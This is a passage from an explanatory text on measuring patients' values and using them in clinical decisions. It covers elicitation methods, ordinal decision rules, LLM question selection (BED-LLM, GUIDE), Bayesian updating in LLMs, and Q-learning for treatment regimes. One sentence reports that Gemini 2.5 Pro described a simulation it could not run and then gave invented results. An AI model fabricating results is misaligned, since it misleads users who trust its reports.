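|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPRIKA | 4.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Standard gamble | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Time trade-off | 3.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Direct weighting | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Best-worst scaling | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The two easiest methods were the least popular, apparently because they gave people too little room to express themselves. Most people (82%) could imagine a doctor using at least one of the methods with them, though several said they would want to discuss the result with the doctor. Three people found the standard gamble and time trade-off too theoretical or distressing.

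These ratings probably make the methods look better than they are, because only 123 of the 258 people who started the survey finished it, and those who found it hard may have been more likely to leave. About 60% of those who finished had a university degree. Fusiak and colleagues also did not check whether the five methods gave the same person the same ranking of treatments, so we can't tell from these ratings which method to believe. Most participants agreed that the methods had helped them become aware of their preferences, but they might have said this whether they had discovered an old preference or formed a new one.

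### Telling error, context and change apart

An inconsistent answer can have three causes. The patient may have a fixed value and report it with random error, her answer may depend on the type of question, or her values may have changed since the last time. A study could separate these by asking the same people two types of question, several times each, on two dates:

| Explanation | Repeating one type of question | Switching to the other type | Asking again months later |
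|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Answers scatter around an average | Same average | Same averages |
| Dependence on context | Answers scatter around an average | Different average | Same gap between types |
| Real change | Answers scatter around an average | Same average | Both averages move together |

Suppose Ruth is choosing between treatments A and B, and A is better if her weight on survival is above 0.625. Her doctor measures that weight five times by pairwise comparisons and five times by asking her to divide 100 points, then repeats all ten measurements six months later. Her individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, so each average of five has a standard error of about 0.045.

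If all four averages are close to 0.6, random error explains the variation, and more questions will give a better estimate. If comparisons average 0.55 and points average 0.75 on both dates, her answers depend on the type of question. Asking more questions of either type would make the doctor surer of that type's average without resolving the disagreement, and his choice of method would decide her treatment. If both methods average 0.7 on the first date and 0.45 on the second, her values have probably changed. The doctor would have to give her the same medical facts on both dates, since news about a treatment can change her choice without changing her values.

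Real answers could show all three patterns at once. People also remember what they said before, which makes their preferences look more stable than they are. Few patients would sit through 20 measurements, so researchers would have to run such a study with volunteers.

If Ruth's answers vary because of random error, the doctor needs more of them, but if her preferences are really changing, the doctor should ask again before each major decision. When two methods give conflicting results, the doctor can show Ruth both and let her reconsider. Nine of the 11 students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed changed an answer when they saw the conflict. But the interviewer pressed harder if they held out, so some may have given in instead of working out what they preferred.

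### Living with an illness

Real change is the hardest of the three to study, because it may take years and depend on events that researchers can't arrange. Suppose Daniel has the prostate operation after all and leaks urine afterwards. Before surgery, he gave life with leakage a utility of 0.7. Two years later he is coaching again and gives it 0.9.

He may have been wrong about what leakage would be like. He may be using the scale differently because he has met men with far worse problems. Or he may have come to care less about embarrassment. The utility rises by 0.2 in all three cases, but his values have changed only in the last. His doctor could look for the cause by asking him to rate other conditions and to say what he had expected before the operation. If he had expected to give up coaching, much of the rise may come from a bad forecast.

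The cause affects how the doctor should advise the next patient. If men tend to overestimate how much leakage will upset them, she should tell him what men who live with it report. If men's values change after surgery, she has to decide whether to follow the values he has today or the ones he would probably acquire, and no measurement can settle that.

The same problem affects utilities from healthy volunteers, including the members of the public who supplied the new British values. Fusiak and colleagues point out that patients know how much a disease interferes with their daily lives, while many participants in their study had to imagine it. The experiments on bets and wording show that people's answers can vary even when their values have had no time to change. None of these experiments followed people into a serious illness, so they don't show how stable values are over a course of treatment.

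### The case for ordinal rules

If answers about values are so uneven, a doctor might do better not to calculate with them. Sengupta and Panda, both dermatologists, argue that clinical AI should by default use ordinal rules, which depend on the order of the options, not on how far apart they are.

A lexicographic rule compares options on the most important attribute and considers the next one only if there is a tie. If Ruth puts survival first, the rule picks treatment A, which scores 0.9 on survival against 0.6 for B, regardless of how well she could function afterwards. A fast-and-frugal tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and the answer to any of them can settle the decision. Doctors have discussed such a tree for deciding whether to admit people with chest pain to a coronary care unit. Both rules are non-compensatory, meaning a good result on a later attribute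 can't make up for a bad one on an earlier attribute.

Part of Sengupta and Panda's case is about measurement. A patient who says that her pain is "moderate" and not "severe" has given an order, and nothing in her answer shows how far apart the two levels are. The other part is about errors. Let Δ be the true difference in expected utility between the better option and the other one, and let the error in the estimated difference have a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then

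P(choosing the wrong option) = Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

For Ruth's two treatments, U(A) − U(B) = 0.8w − 0.5, where w is her weight on survival. If her true weight is 0.65, A is better by 0.02. If the doctor measures 0.60, B appears better by 0.02, so an error of 0.05 in one weight reverses the recommendation. If the measured weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, the measured difference in utility has a standard deviation σ of 0.08, and the chance of recommending the wrong treatment is Φ(−0.25), or 40%. If her true weight were 0.85, that chance would be about 1%. Sengupta and Panda add that real errors are often worse than those assumed in this formula, because clinical data contain systematic biases and occasional very large mistakes.

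Sengupta and Panda's main example is a patient with severe psoriasis, a low income and a history of alcoholism. A program that adds up scores might recommend an expensive biologic drug the patient can't afford, because its high scores for efficacy and safety outweigh its low score for cost. Or it might recommend methotrexate, because several small advantages outweigh the danger to the liver. Their alternative first removes drugs the patient can't afford. It then sorts the rest into low, moderate and high risk, and keeps only the drugs in the safest class available. If several drugs remain and the differences between them are too small to matter, the program asks the patient a short question about preferences.

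### Trade-offs in the order and the cut-offs

If the utility function is right, the 40% error rate does Ruth little harm, because choosing B when A is better by 0.02 loses only 0.02. Wrong choices are most common where the options are nearly equal. The lexicographic rule is stable, but it can still be wrong for the patient. If Ruth's true weight on survival were 0.3, A would be worth 0.48 to her and B 0.74, so putting survival first would lose 0.26 every time.

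The order of the questions also contains a trade-off. Suppose a tree first rejects any treatment that could take away Ruth's speech, then checks whether the remaining treatments would add at least six months of life. It would reject a treatment that adds a year but threatens her speech. A tree that started with survival and accepted any treatment adding at least six months would accept that treatment. Someone has to choose between these trees, and also decide whether "could" means a 1% risk or a 20% risk.

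Cut-offs can even produce the kind of circular preference that cost the student with the bets his points. Suppose a rule puts survival first but treats differences of less than two months as ties, to be settled by function:

| Treatment | Expected survival | Function |
|---|---|---|
| X | 12 months | 0.9 |
| Y | 13.5 months | 0.6 |
| Z | 15 months | 0.3 |

X beats Y on function, and Y beats Z on function, but Z beats X on survival. Under this rule, no option is best, and the recommendation could depend on which pair the doctor considers first. The rule can also be as fragile as a weighted sum, since a small error in an estimate can move a difference across the two-month threshold.

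The psoriasis example is a weaker objection to expected utility than it seems. A patient who can't afford a drug won't take it, so the outcome of prescribing it is no treatment. An analyst who scored outcomes instead of the features of drugs would give that prescription a low value. As Sengupta and Panda define it, the risk filter keeps only drugs in the lowest available risk class. A patient who would accept slightly more risk for much clearer skin can't express that preference, because the program removes the riskier drugs before eliciting preferences.

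Ordinal answers also depend on how the question is asked. In the experiments with bets, students ranked the bets differently when choosing between them than when pricing them, and in the lung cancer studies the wording changed which treatment ranked first. A ranking alone can't settle many risky decisions, as the example of the two walkers and the umbrella showed.

Sengupta and Panda accept some of these limits. They would still use well-measured utilities to break ties, and they warn that their rules can be too cautious if the cut-offs have no clinical basis. Their advice to show every acceptable option, along with the preference that decides between them, is sound but doesn't require ordinal rules. A decision analyst could also tell Ruth that A suits her if survival matters to her more than a certain amount, and B if it matters less.

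Their paper is a perspective article, with no trial or patient data. They predict that ordinal systems will help most when options are nearly equal, hold up better as medical practice changes, and lead to fewer unnecessary tests. They propose measuring stability by how often a small change in the data changes the recommendation. A program that recommended surgery to everyone would get a perfect score on that measure, so researchers running a trial would also have to check whether the recommendations matched what patients had said they wanted.

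## How to choose the next question when few can be asked

If Ruth will answer only a dozen questions, her doctor shouldn't ask about things he could guess or that won't affect her treatment. An LLM has learned a lot from its training text about how people describe their priorities, so one option is to let it conduct the interview using that knowledge. Some researchers think a program must also track what is still unknown about the person and calculate which question would help most. Experiments can partly settle this disagreement, and their results have changed as models have improved.

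### Expected information gain

The calculation uses entropy, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. Let θ stand for a person's values and y for her answer to a question x. The expected information gain of x is the entropy of θ now, minus its average entropy after the answer:

EIG(x) = H(θ) − average over y of H(θ given y)

This is hard to compute if θ is a paragraph describing what someone cares about, because nobody can list every possible paragraph. Fortunately, we can turn the formula round. The joint entropy of θ and y equals H(y) plus the average of H(θ given y), and it also equals H(θ) plus the average of H(y given θ). Setting the two sums equal and rearranging gives

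EIG(x) = H(y) − average over θ of H(y given θ)

This is the entropy of the answer minus its expected entropy given the person's values. A question scores well if the doctor can't predict the answer now but could if he knew her values.

In the earlier survey, 30% of people in Ruth's position put comfort first, and 80% of them would refuse a month in intensive care, as would 20% of the rest. The chance that Ruth refuses is therefore 38%, so her answer has an entropy of 0.96 bits. If the doctor knew which group she belonged to, he would still be only 80% sure of her answer, which leaves 0.72 bits. The question's expected gain is the difference, 0.24 bits. This gain is positive because it averages over both answers, even though a refusal would make him slightly less certain about her group by moving the chance that she puts comfort first from 30% to 63%, which is closer to an even split.

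The second term removes questions that are unpredictable for irrelevant reasons. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking about ice cream to learn someone's taste in films. The answer is hard to predict, but knowing the person's taste in films perfectly would not make it easier, so the expected gain is zero.

### Information that changes no decision

A question can tell the doctor a lot about Ruth without helping him choose her treatment. The value of information measures only the improvement in the decision:

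VOI(x) = average over y of [best expected utility given y] − best expected utility now

Treatment A is better for Ruth than B if her weight on survival is above 0.625. Suppose her answers have shown that the weight is above 0.75, with every value from there to 1 equally likely. Asking whether it is above 0.875 would halve the remaining range and yield one bit, the most that any yes-or-no question can. But A is the better treatment throughout this range, so the value of information is zero and the doctor should stop asking.

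The two measures can also disagree earlier in the interview. If the doctor knows only that the weight is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, with all values equally likely, he could split the range at either of two points:

| Question splits the range at | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.625 | 0.81 bits | 0.0125 |

Before asking, he would choose A. If he asks whether Ruth's weight is above or below 0.75 and it is below, her expected weight is 0.625, where the treatments are equally good, so he has no reason to switch. If he asks about 0.625 instead, there is a one-in-four chance that her weight is below it. B would then be better by 0.05 on average, so the question has an expected gain of 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125.

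To calculate the value of information, however, the doctor needs a list of treatments and a utility for each outcome. When the same answers will guide decisions nobody has foreseen, as in a long illness, learning about the person's values in general is a reasonable substitute. VISTA similarly chose its questions by information gain because it had to predict many answers.

### How BED-LLM chooses a question

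Choudhury and colleagues designed BED-LLM to add this calculation to an ordinary LLM without retraining it. They tested it mainly on 20 Questions, a game in which the player has to identify a hidden animal, celebrity or thing by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. Each turn has five steps:

1. The LLM lists about 15 hypotheses that fit the answers so far. It writes them as a single varied list, because separate guesses cluster on a few famous names such as Vincent van Gogh.
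2. The LLM estimates how likely each earlier answer would be under each hypothesis. The program discards any hypothesis that gives one of those answers a probability below 0.2, and treats the rest as equally likely. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had learned that the person was male but still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks, and this check removed them.
3. The LLM proposes 15 questions that would divide the remaining hypotheses.
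4. For each question, the LLM estimates the probability of each answer under every hypothesis, and the program computes the expected information gain with the second formula above. In the paper's illustration, asking whether the person is European scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. Asking whether they prefer thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because even someone who knew who the person was couldn't say.
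5. The program asks the question with the highest score, records the answer and starts again.

The LLM draws on its background knowledge to supply the hypotheses, questions and probabilities, and the program combines them. Choudhury and colleagues compared BED-LLM with simply prompting the LLM to ask a good next question. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 72B. BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points on average.

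They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. With GPT-4o, the success rates were:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Direct prompting, with written reasoning first | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| BED-LLM, but the LLM picks the question by its own judgment | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM without discarding hypotheses | 25% | 52% | 19% |
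| BED-LLM without the second term of the formula | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Full BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Checking hypotheses against earlier answers made the largest difference. Without this check, GPT-4o often failed to use those answers, despite having ample information about animals.

The second experiment was closer to eliciting values. An LLM wrote 200 profiles of people's taste in films, based on real ratings. Another LLM played each person, answered five multiple-choice questions and scored ten recommended films from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from direct prompting, but the gains were smaller than in 20 Questions and were clearest when the questioner and the simulated person were different models. Dropping the second term removed the advantage. Tastes are probably harder to narrow down than animals because they overlap, so learning that someone likes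 slow films rules out far fewer possibilities than learning that an animal has feathers.

### GUIDE and investment choices

BED-LLM represents a person's values as text. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to conduct the conversation but represents the person's values as an explicit utility function, which is a weighted sum of dimensions such as risk tolerance. It represents uncertainty about the weights with 200 possible sets of weights, and each answer makes some sets more probable and others less.

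GUIDE can ask a person to choose between two portfolios, say which of two dimensions matters more, or confirm a rule such as a limit on volatility. It also treats free text as evidence, so "I love volatility" raises the probability of weights that favour risk. It looks for missing dimensions early in the conversation, then concentrates on the weights.

GUIDE picks the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the ranking of the options, with some corrections. This is closer to the value of information than BED-LLM's score is. Once Ruth's weight is known to be above 0.75, the ranking of her two treatments is settled and further questions score zero. But with 75 portfolios, a question that only helps determine which one ranks 60th still counts as informative.

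Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five types of investor, with 50 simulated conversations for each. After one question, GUIDE's average regret, measured against each investor's best portfolio, was 0.278, compared with 0.678 for OPEN and 0.651 for PEBOL, two earlier systems. After five questions, it was 0.038, more than 90% below both.

Most of GUIDE's early advantage came from its search for relevant dimensions and from starting with patterns in a survey of American investors, such as the tendency of cryptocurrency owners to tolerate risk. A version that kept both but could ask only for pairwise comparisons had a regret of 0.279 after one question, almost the same as the full version. Versions without the survey data, the search, or both had regrets above 0.44.

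GUIDE compares less favourably with strong LLMs that ask questions unaided. Against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini, it reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five investor types and was competitive for the others. Its lead over OPEN and PEBOL may also be partly due to the underlying models, since GUIDE ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other two ran on GPT-5.4 mini.

Claude Sonnet 5 played the clients in place of real investors, and each client had a hidden utility function that was a weighted sum, the form GUIDE assumes. The test therefore shows that GUIDE can recover such weights quickly, but not how well it would work for people whose preferences have another form or are still unsettled.

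### Whether LLMs learn from the answers

A well-chosen question helps only if the program draws the right conclusion from the answer. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, using a task and models from earlier work by Qiu and colleagues. In each of five rounds, an LLM recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, stops and price. It then learns which flight the user preferred. The user's preferences stay fixed, so the researchers can calculate what an ideal Bayesian assistant would recommend after each round.

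Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B to reproduce the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, and another to pick the flights users preferred. With new users, the first copy agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%. The original model agreed close to one third of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

Training on the right answers worked less well, probably because the right answer in the early rounds often depends on preferences the user hasn't revealed yet and so teaches the model little about weighing evidence. The measure also favours the first copy because it counts agreement with the assistant that copy was trained to imitate.

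Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that the second copy's internal activity contained more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. When they transferred the first copy's internal estimates into the second, the second copy's recommendations improved but remained worse than the first's.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) found a similar gap in seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, a model saw up to 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types. It had to identify the type and predict the user's rating of another film. Errors were scored from 0, a perfect match with the Bayesian answer, to 100, the worst possible. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the error in identifying the user's type fell from 61 to 45, but the error in predicting the rating rose from 28 to 53. Some error was unavoidable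 because the Bayesian calculation used more detailed information about each type than the models received.

In another task, simulated patients described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on their own diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the best models gave the patient's true reporting style a probability of about 80%, but their judgments of how urgently the patient needed care barely improved as more messages arrived. Several models did better when the researchers added the model's own guess about the patient's style to the question. Even with patients who reported accurately, five of the seven models gave the correct level of urgency a lower probability after talking with the patient than after reading the same symptoms as plain notes.

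An LLM could likewise infer that Ruth puts comfort first and still recommend what suits the average patient. GUIDE avoids this by calculating the recommendation from the inferred weights.

### Reasoning before answering

Both of these studies read the models' choices directly from the probabilities of the next word, so the models could not reason first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how newer models do when they can reason before answering. In one task, a model had to identify an invented protein from a series of test results, given all the probabilities needed for an exact answer. In a small example, the correct probability of the leading candidate was 97%. Gemma 4 31B put it at 64% without reasoning and 97% with it.

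When the problem had no exact formula, reasoning alone was not enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the simulation it needed but could not run, then reported invented results. It gave a probability of 85% for a protein whose true probability was 26%. Once it could run Python code, its answers were close to correct.

Filbry and colleagues then rebuilt BED-LLM for two Gemma 4 models and Qwen 3.6 35B, and compared it with a single prompt to the same models in reasoning mode. The prompt did as well as BED-LLM throughout the game, and sometimes better. So the external program lost its advantage within about a year, at least for guessing animals. The model still reasoned explicitly about uncertainty, but without outside help, because the prompt told it to list possible animals, propose questions, calculate each question's expected information gain and ask the best one.

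A separate record of the model's beliefs still seems useful when an interview spans several conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 presidential election and, in a separate chat, a 55% chance that someone else would. Such contradictions were much rarer within a single chat. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record for this reason and so that people can inspect it.

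Another option is to train a model to ask informative questions, which avoids most of the calculation during the interview. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, rewarded Qwen2.5 models both for expected information gain and for guessing correctly in 20 Questions. The 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled its success rate, but the 14-billion-parameter model gained only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The trained models beat BED-LLM in two of four comparisons, using less than a twenty-fifth of the computation. The smaller model also got better at seeking information in a medical diagnosis test it had not trained on.

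None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which may handle evidence even better. But a model that calculates correctly still needs correct probabilities, and in the protein task the researchers supplied them. An estimate of how often people who put comfort first refuse intensive care has to come from a survey or from the LLM's background knowledge. That knowledge can replace questions that nearly everyone would answer the same way, but not the ones that would show how Ruth differs from other patients.

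### When to stop

BED-LLM uses a fixed number of questions. GUIDE stops asking when its uncertainty about the ranking has stayed low for several turns and further checks support the recommendation. For a single decision, assistance games offer a more direct rule, which is to stop when asking is more trouble than the answers are worth.

Extra questions can also make the recommendation worse. Tiwari and colleagues switched off the stopping rule and ran every conversation for 15 turns. For two investor types in particular, GUIDE's regret fell quickly and then fluctuated, while the version limited to pairwise comparisons improved more steadily and ended with lower regret. They think late questions of a less-used type looked informative but disturbed estimates that were already good.

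### Wrong answers

Errors reduce the information gained from each question. If Ruth gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, a question that splits the possibilities in half provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits instead of one. Twelve such questions provide about as much information as six answered without error.

BED-LLM's cut-off of 0.2 is risky with people who sometimes answer out of character. Suppose that 19% of those who put length of life first would refuse intensive care, instead of 20%. A single refusal from Ruth would then eliminate the hypothesis that she is one of them, even though Bayes' rule would give it a probability of 36%. The check would reject the hypothesis again on every later turn.

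GUIDE never rules out a set of weights because of one comparison. Like VISTA, it assumes people choose the better option more often, but not always. If one option is better by 0.1, GUIDE assumes only a 55% chance that a person picks it, so one answer about a close pair hardly changes the estimate.

Neither method handles answers that change with the type of question, as they did in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with bets. A program that pools several types of answer, as GUIDE does, would treat the conflicting answers as noise and could assign high probability to a compromise that matches none of them.

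### Letting people correct the result

The person herself may be able to spot a wrong inference if the program puts it into words. GUIDE already does this for developers, who can read each pattern from the survey as an English sentence and accept, edit or drop it before any client sees the system. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) extends the idea to the people whose preferences the program is inferring.

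Two films differ in thousands of ways, so a choice between them doesn't reveal which difference mattered. One method addresses this by having an LLM give reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condensing the reasons into about ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth. After each choice, the program shows the person what it would infer, for example that she likes highly emotional films. Depending on the version, she can confirm or remove the statement, or change "like" to "indifferent". The program then looks for weights on the dimensions that fit both her choices and her corrections.

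Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Restricting the model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of unseen choices, and people's corrections could improve those predictions further. Participants also preferred the resulting profiles in direct comparisons. People may like a profile because it flatters them, so the improved predictions are the stronger evidence.

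A program can learn more from one correction than from many observations. If Ruth went ten evenings without her painkiller, a program that only watched her would infer with near certainty that she valued alertness over comfort. If it showed her that conclusion, she could explain that she hadn't taken the painkiller because she can't open the bottle.

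## Planning several treatment decisions from few patients

A doctor who has learned what a patient values still has to work out what each course of treatment would do for her. When treatment comes in stages, the possible courses multiply, but trials stay small and each patient goes through only one course. Some statisticians think a trial of a few hundred people can still support a plan fitted to each patient's priorities. Others would use a program to narrow down the treatments and leave the final choice to the patient and her doctor.

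### Trials that assign treatment twice

Statisticians call a policy for a sequence of treatments a dynamic treatment regime. *Statistical Design and Rationale of the Biomarkers for Evaluating Spine Treatments (BEST)* (Sperger, Kidwell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chronic back pain. A patient who has little confidence in her ability to cope starts with acceptance and commitment therapy, a form of psychotherapy. She continues if it works well, adds a self-care programme if it works partly, and switches to the drug duloxetine if it doesn't work.

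To compare such regimes, researchers run a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART, which assigns treatment at random more than once. BEST is a SMART at twelve American sites, designed for 630 people to complete. It compares the three treatments above and a programme of exercise and manual therapy. After 12 weeks, patients rate how much they have changed on a seven-point scale, where 1 is best, and the rating determines what can happen next:

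- People who answer 1 or 2 and have a low pain score keep their treatment.
- People who answer 1 or 2 but still have a higher pain score add another treatment, chosen at random.
- People who answer 3 or 4 either add a treatment or switch to a new one, also at random.
- People who answer 5 to 7 switch to a new treatment, chosen at random.

People who began with self-care always add a treatment instead of switching, because they can't unlearn the skills it taught them. The main outcome, measured after 24 weeks, combines pain with its effects on enjoyment of life and general activity.

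Because patients are randomly assigned to one of the available options, those who get different second treatments after the same history should be alike on average. In ordinary records they often aren't, since doctors may add a drug for the patients who are suffering most.

However, few patients follow any one regime. Suppose that a quarter of the patients fall into each group on the list and that all the options open to a patient are equally likely. A quarter of patients then start with psychotherapy, as the regime above requires. Of these, everyone who continues also follows the regime's second step, as do a third of those who must add or must switch and a sixth of those who could do either. About 72 of the 630 patients therefore follow the whole regime. There are 189 such regimes, even ignoring age and medical history, so too few patients follow each one to compare them one by one.

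### Working backwards with Q-learning

Q-learning makes better use of the same patients by estimating one decision at a time. The name comes from the function Q(h, a), the expected final result for a patient with history h who gets treatment a now and the best available treatment at every later decision. The program starts with the last decision and works backwards, as in the example of Ana's biopsy. We knew the probabilities in that example, but here the program has to estimate them from the trial.

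Suppose a simpler trial has only two treatments and gives these results, with improvement in points on a ten-point scale:

| First treatment | Response | Share of those who started it | Second treatment | Average final improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Good | 50% | Continue | 4.0 |
| Exercise | Poor | 50% | Add duloxetine | 2.5 |
| Exercise | Poor | (same people) | Switch to duloxetine | 0.5 |
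| Duloxetine | Good | 60% | Continue | 3.5 |
| Duloxetine | Poor | 40% | Add exercise | 1.8 |
| Duloxetine | Poor | (same people) | Switch to exercise | 1.6 |

People with a poor response had an equal chance of adding or switching. If we average the final improvement of everyone who started on each treatment, duloxetine looks slightly better, at 2.78 points against 2.75 for exercise. But the average for exercise includes people who then switched to duloxetine, which no doctor would recommend after seeing these results. Q-learning corrects for this:

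1. The program fits a regression that predicts the final improvement from the patient's history and second treatment. Here the predictions are the figures in the last column.
2. It replaces each patient's result with the prediction for the best second treatment. Someone who did poorly on exercise and then switched counts as 2.5, not 0.5.
3. It fits another regression that predicts these new values from the first treatment and what the doctor knew at the start. Exercise now scores 0.5 × 4.0 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 3.25, and duloxetine scores 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 2.82.
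4. It recommends the first treatment with the higher score, which is exercise.

In a real trial the regressions also include facts such as age and mood, so the recommendation can differ between patients.

The second step is risky when the trial is small, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If two treatments both bring 2.0 points and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5, the one that looks better will appear to bring 2.28 points on average. That error then affects the choice of first treatment.

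### Adding the patient's priorities

Ordinary Q-learning maximises one score, so two people with the same history get the same recommendation even if one cares mostly about pain and the other about being able to work. In 2018, Butler and colleagues published a method that accounts for these differences. Patients answer yes-or-no questions, and the method uses their answers to estimate how much each of them cares about one outcome, such as relief of symptoms, compared with another, such as avoiding side effects. It weights the two outcomes accordingly and then applies Q-learning. The method handles a single decision between two treatments. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* describes a successor, SAPP-Q-Learning, which trades off quality of life against survival.

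*Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (Zhong and Wang, 2026) allows for several stages, more than two treatments at each stage, and preferences that change between stages. To stop errors building up, the method starts from each patient's actual result and adds only the estimated loss from a poor choice of later treatment. In simulations with 300 patients and one decision, it found the best treatment for 87% of patients, compared with 71% for Butler and colleagues' method. With 1,000 patients and two decisions, each among three treatments, it found the best treatment at both decisions for 82 to 92% of patients.

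The one-decision comparison couldn't show whether the method gives different treatments to people who differ only in their priorities. Two of the patient's background characteristics determined which treatment was best, whatever the patient wanted. The program also sorted patients into groups by such characteristics and gave everyone in a group the same treatment.

### Estimating values and outcomes separately

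Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, present a more general method, which they revised in 2026. As in decision analysis, each patient's utility is a weighted sum of her outcomes, but the program can't observe her weights directly. The key step is that, under the method's assumptions,

expected utility of treatment a = (expected weights, given her history) · (expected outcomes, given her history and a)

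where the dot means multiplying each weight by its outcome and adding the results. The program can therefore estimate the two parts separately. Every patient in the trial helps to show what the treatments do, whatever that patient wanted, and the questionnaires show what each patient wants. Nobody has to find a large group of people who share both a patient's condition and her priorities.

Suppose Elena has back pain, and that treatment a would give her 0.6 for pain relief and 0.2 for function, while b would give her 0.3 and 0.8. If her expected weights are 0.7 for pain and 0.3 for function, a is better:

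a: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48

b: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45

If her expected weights are both 0.5, b scores higher, 0.55 to 0.40. The recommendation changes when her weight on pain exceeds two thirds. For earlier decisions, the program works backwards as before, using this weighted score instead of a single outcome.

BEST collects three kinds of evidence about the weights: 12 choices between pairs of scenarios, a ranking of three outcomes, and a rating of how satisfied the patient is with her latest treatment. The satisfaction rating, combined with the treatment's results, helps show what matters to her. If Elena is very satisfied when her pain has eased but she still can't climb the stairs, she probably cares more about pain.

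### When preferences affect the results

The equation assumes what Zitovsky and colleagues call sequential preference independence. Under this assumption, once we know everything on record about a patient, including her questionnaire answers, learning more about her preferences would not help us predict which treatment she gets or how well she does on it.

Random assignment ensures that the first part holds. In ordinary records it can fail, for instance if Elena told her doctor that she hates feeling drowsy and he avoided duloxetine for that reason, but nobody wrote the reason down.

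The second part can fail even in a randomised trial. People who care more about function may do their exercises more faithfully and so benefit more. Suppose that half of the patients with a certain history put a weight of 0.8 on function and the other half 0.2, and that their questionnaire answers don't distinguish the two groups. With exercise, the first group reaches a function score of 0.8 and the second 0.4. Multiplying the average weight by the average score gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, but the true average contribution of function to their utility is (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4)/2 = 0.36. The method would undervalue exercise by 0.06, twice the gap between Elena's two treatments when her weights were 0.7 and 0.3. A better questionnaire would help, because the assumption only concerns preferences that the answers don't capture.

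*Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) covers a related case, in which a treatment's average effect can differ between people who prefer it and people who prefer the alternative. The paper shows that the best rule for assigning treatment can then differ from a naive one.

Latent Utility Q-Learning also treats a patient's weights as fixed. It uses later questionnaires to refine its estimate of those weights, so if Elena comes to care more about function after a year of pain, the program will blend her old priorities with her new ones. Zhong and Wang's method instead makes a new estimate of preferences at each stage.

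### Acting on uncertain weights

Elena's true weight on pain can be very uncertain even when its expected value is 0.7. Suppose there is a 40% chance that she cares only about pain and a 60% chance that she weighs pain and function equally. Her expected weight on pain is still 0.7, so the standard policy recommends treatment a. Zitovsky and colleagues offer two alternatives. The modal policy picks the treatment most likely to be best for her, which is b. The robust policy picks the treatment with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible weights. If the range includes both possibilities, treatment a is worth at least 0.40 to her and b might be worth only 0.30, so this policy picks a.

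They also prove a limit on how much expected utility the modal policy can lose. If the chosen treatment has probability α of being the best for her, the expected loss at one decision is at most

√((1 − α)/α) × (standard deviation of the difference in utility)

For Elena, this gives a limit of about 0.18, but the actual loss is only 0.03. The limit shrinks as her answers make the weights more certain.

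### Simulations based on the back pain trial

Zitovsky and colleagues tested their method on simulated patients. They copied BEST's four treatments, two stages and three questionnaires, but generated the treatment effects and preferences themselves, so the results don't show which treatments help back pain. They compared four ways of learning a policy: their own method, one that maximised the unweighted average of the three outcomes, one that maximised the last satisfaction rating, and a version of their method that was given each patient's true weights. The table shows the average gain over the random treatment in the simulated trial, across 400 runs, with each outcome on a scale from 0 to 10.

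| Patients | True weights known | Latent Utility Q-Learning | Plain average | Last satisfaction rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.169 | 0.155 | 0.148 | 0.076 |
| 600 | 0.190 | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.116 |
| 1,200 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.180 | 0.153 |
| 2,400 | 0.225 | 0.213 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| 4,800 | 0.303 | 0.288 | 0.277 | 0.341 |

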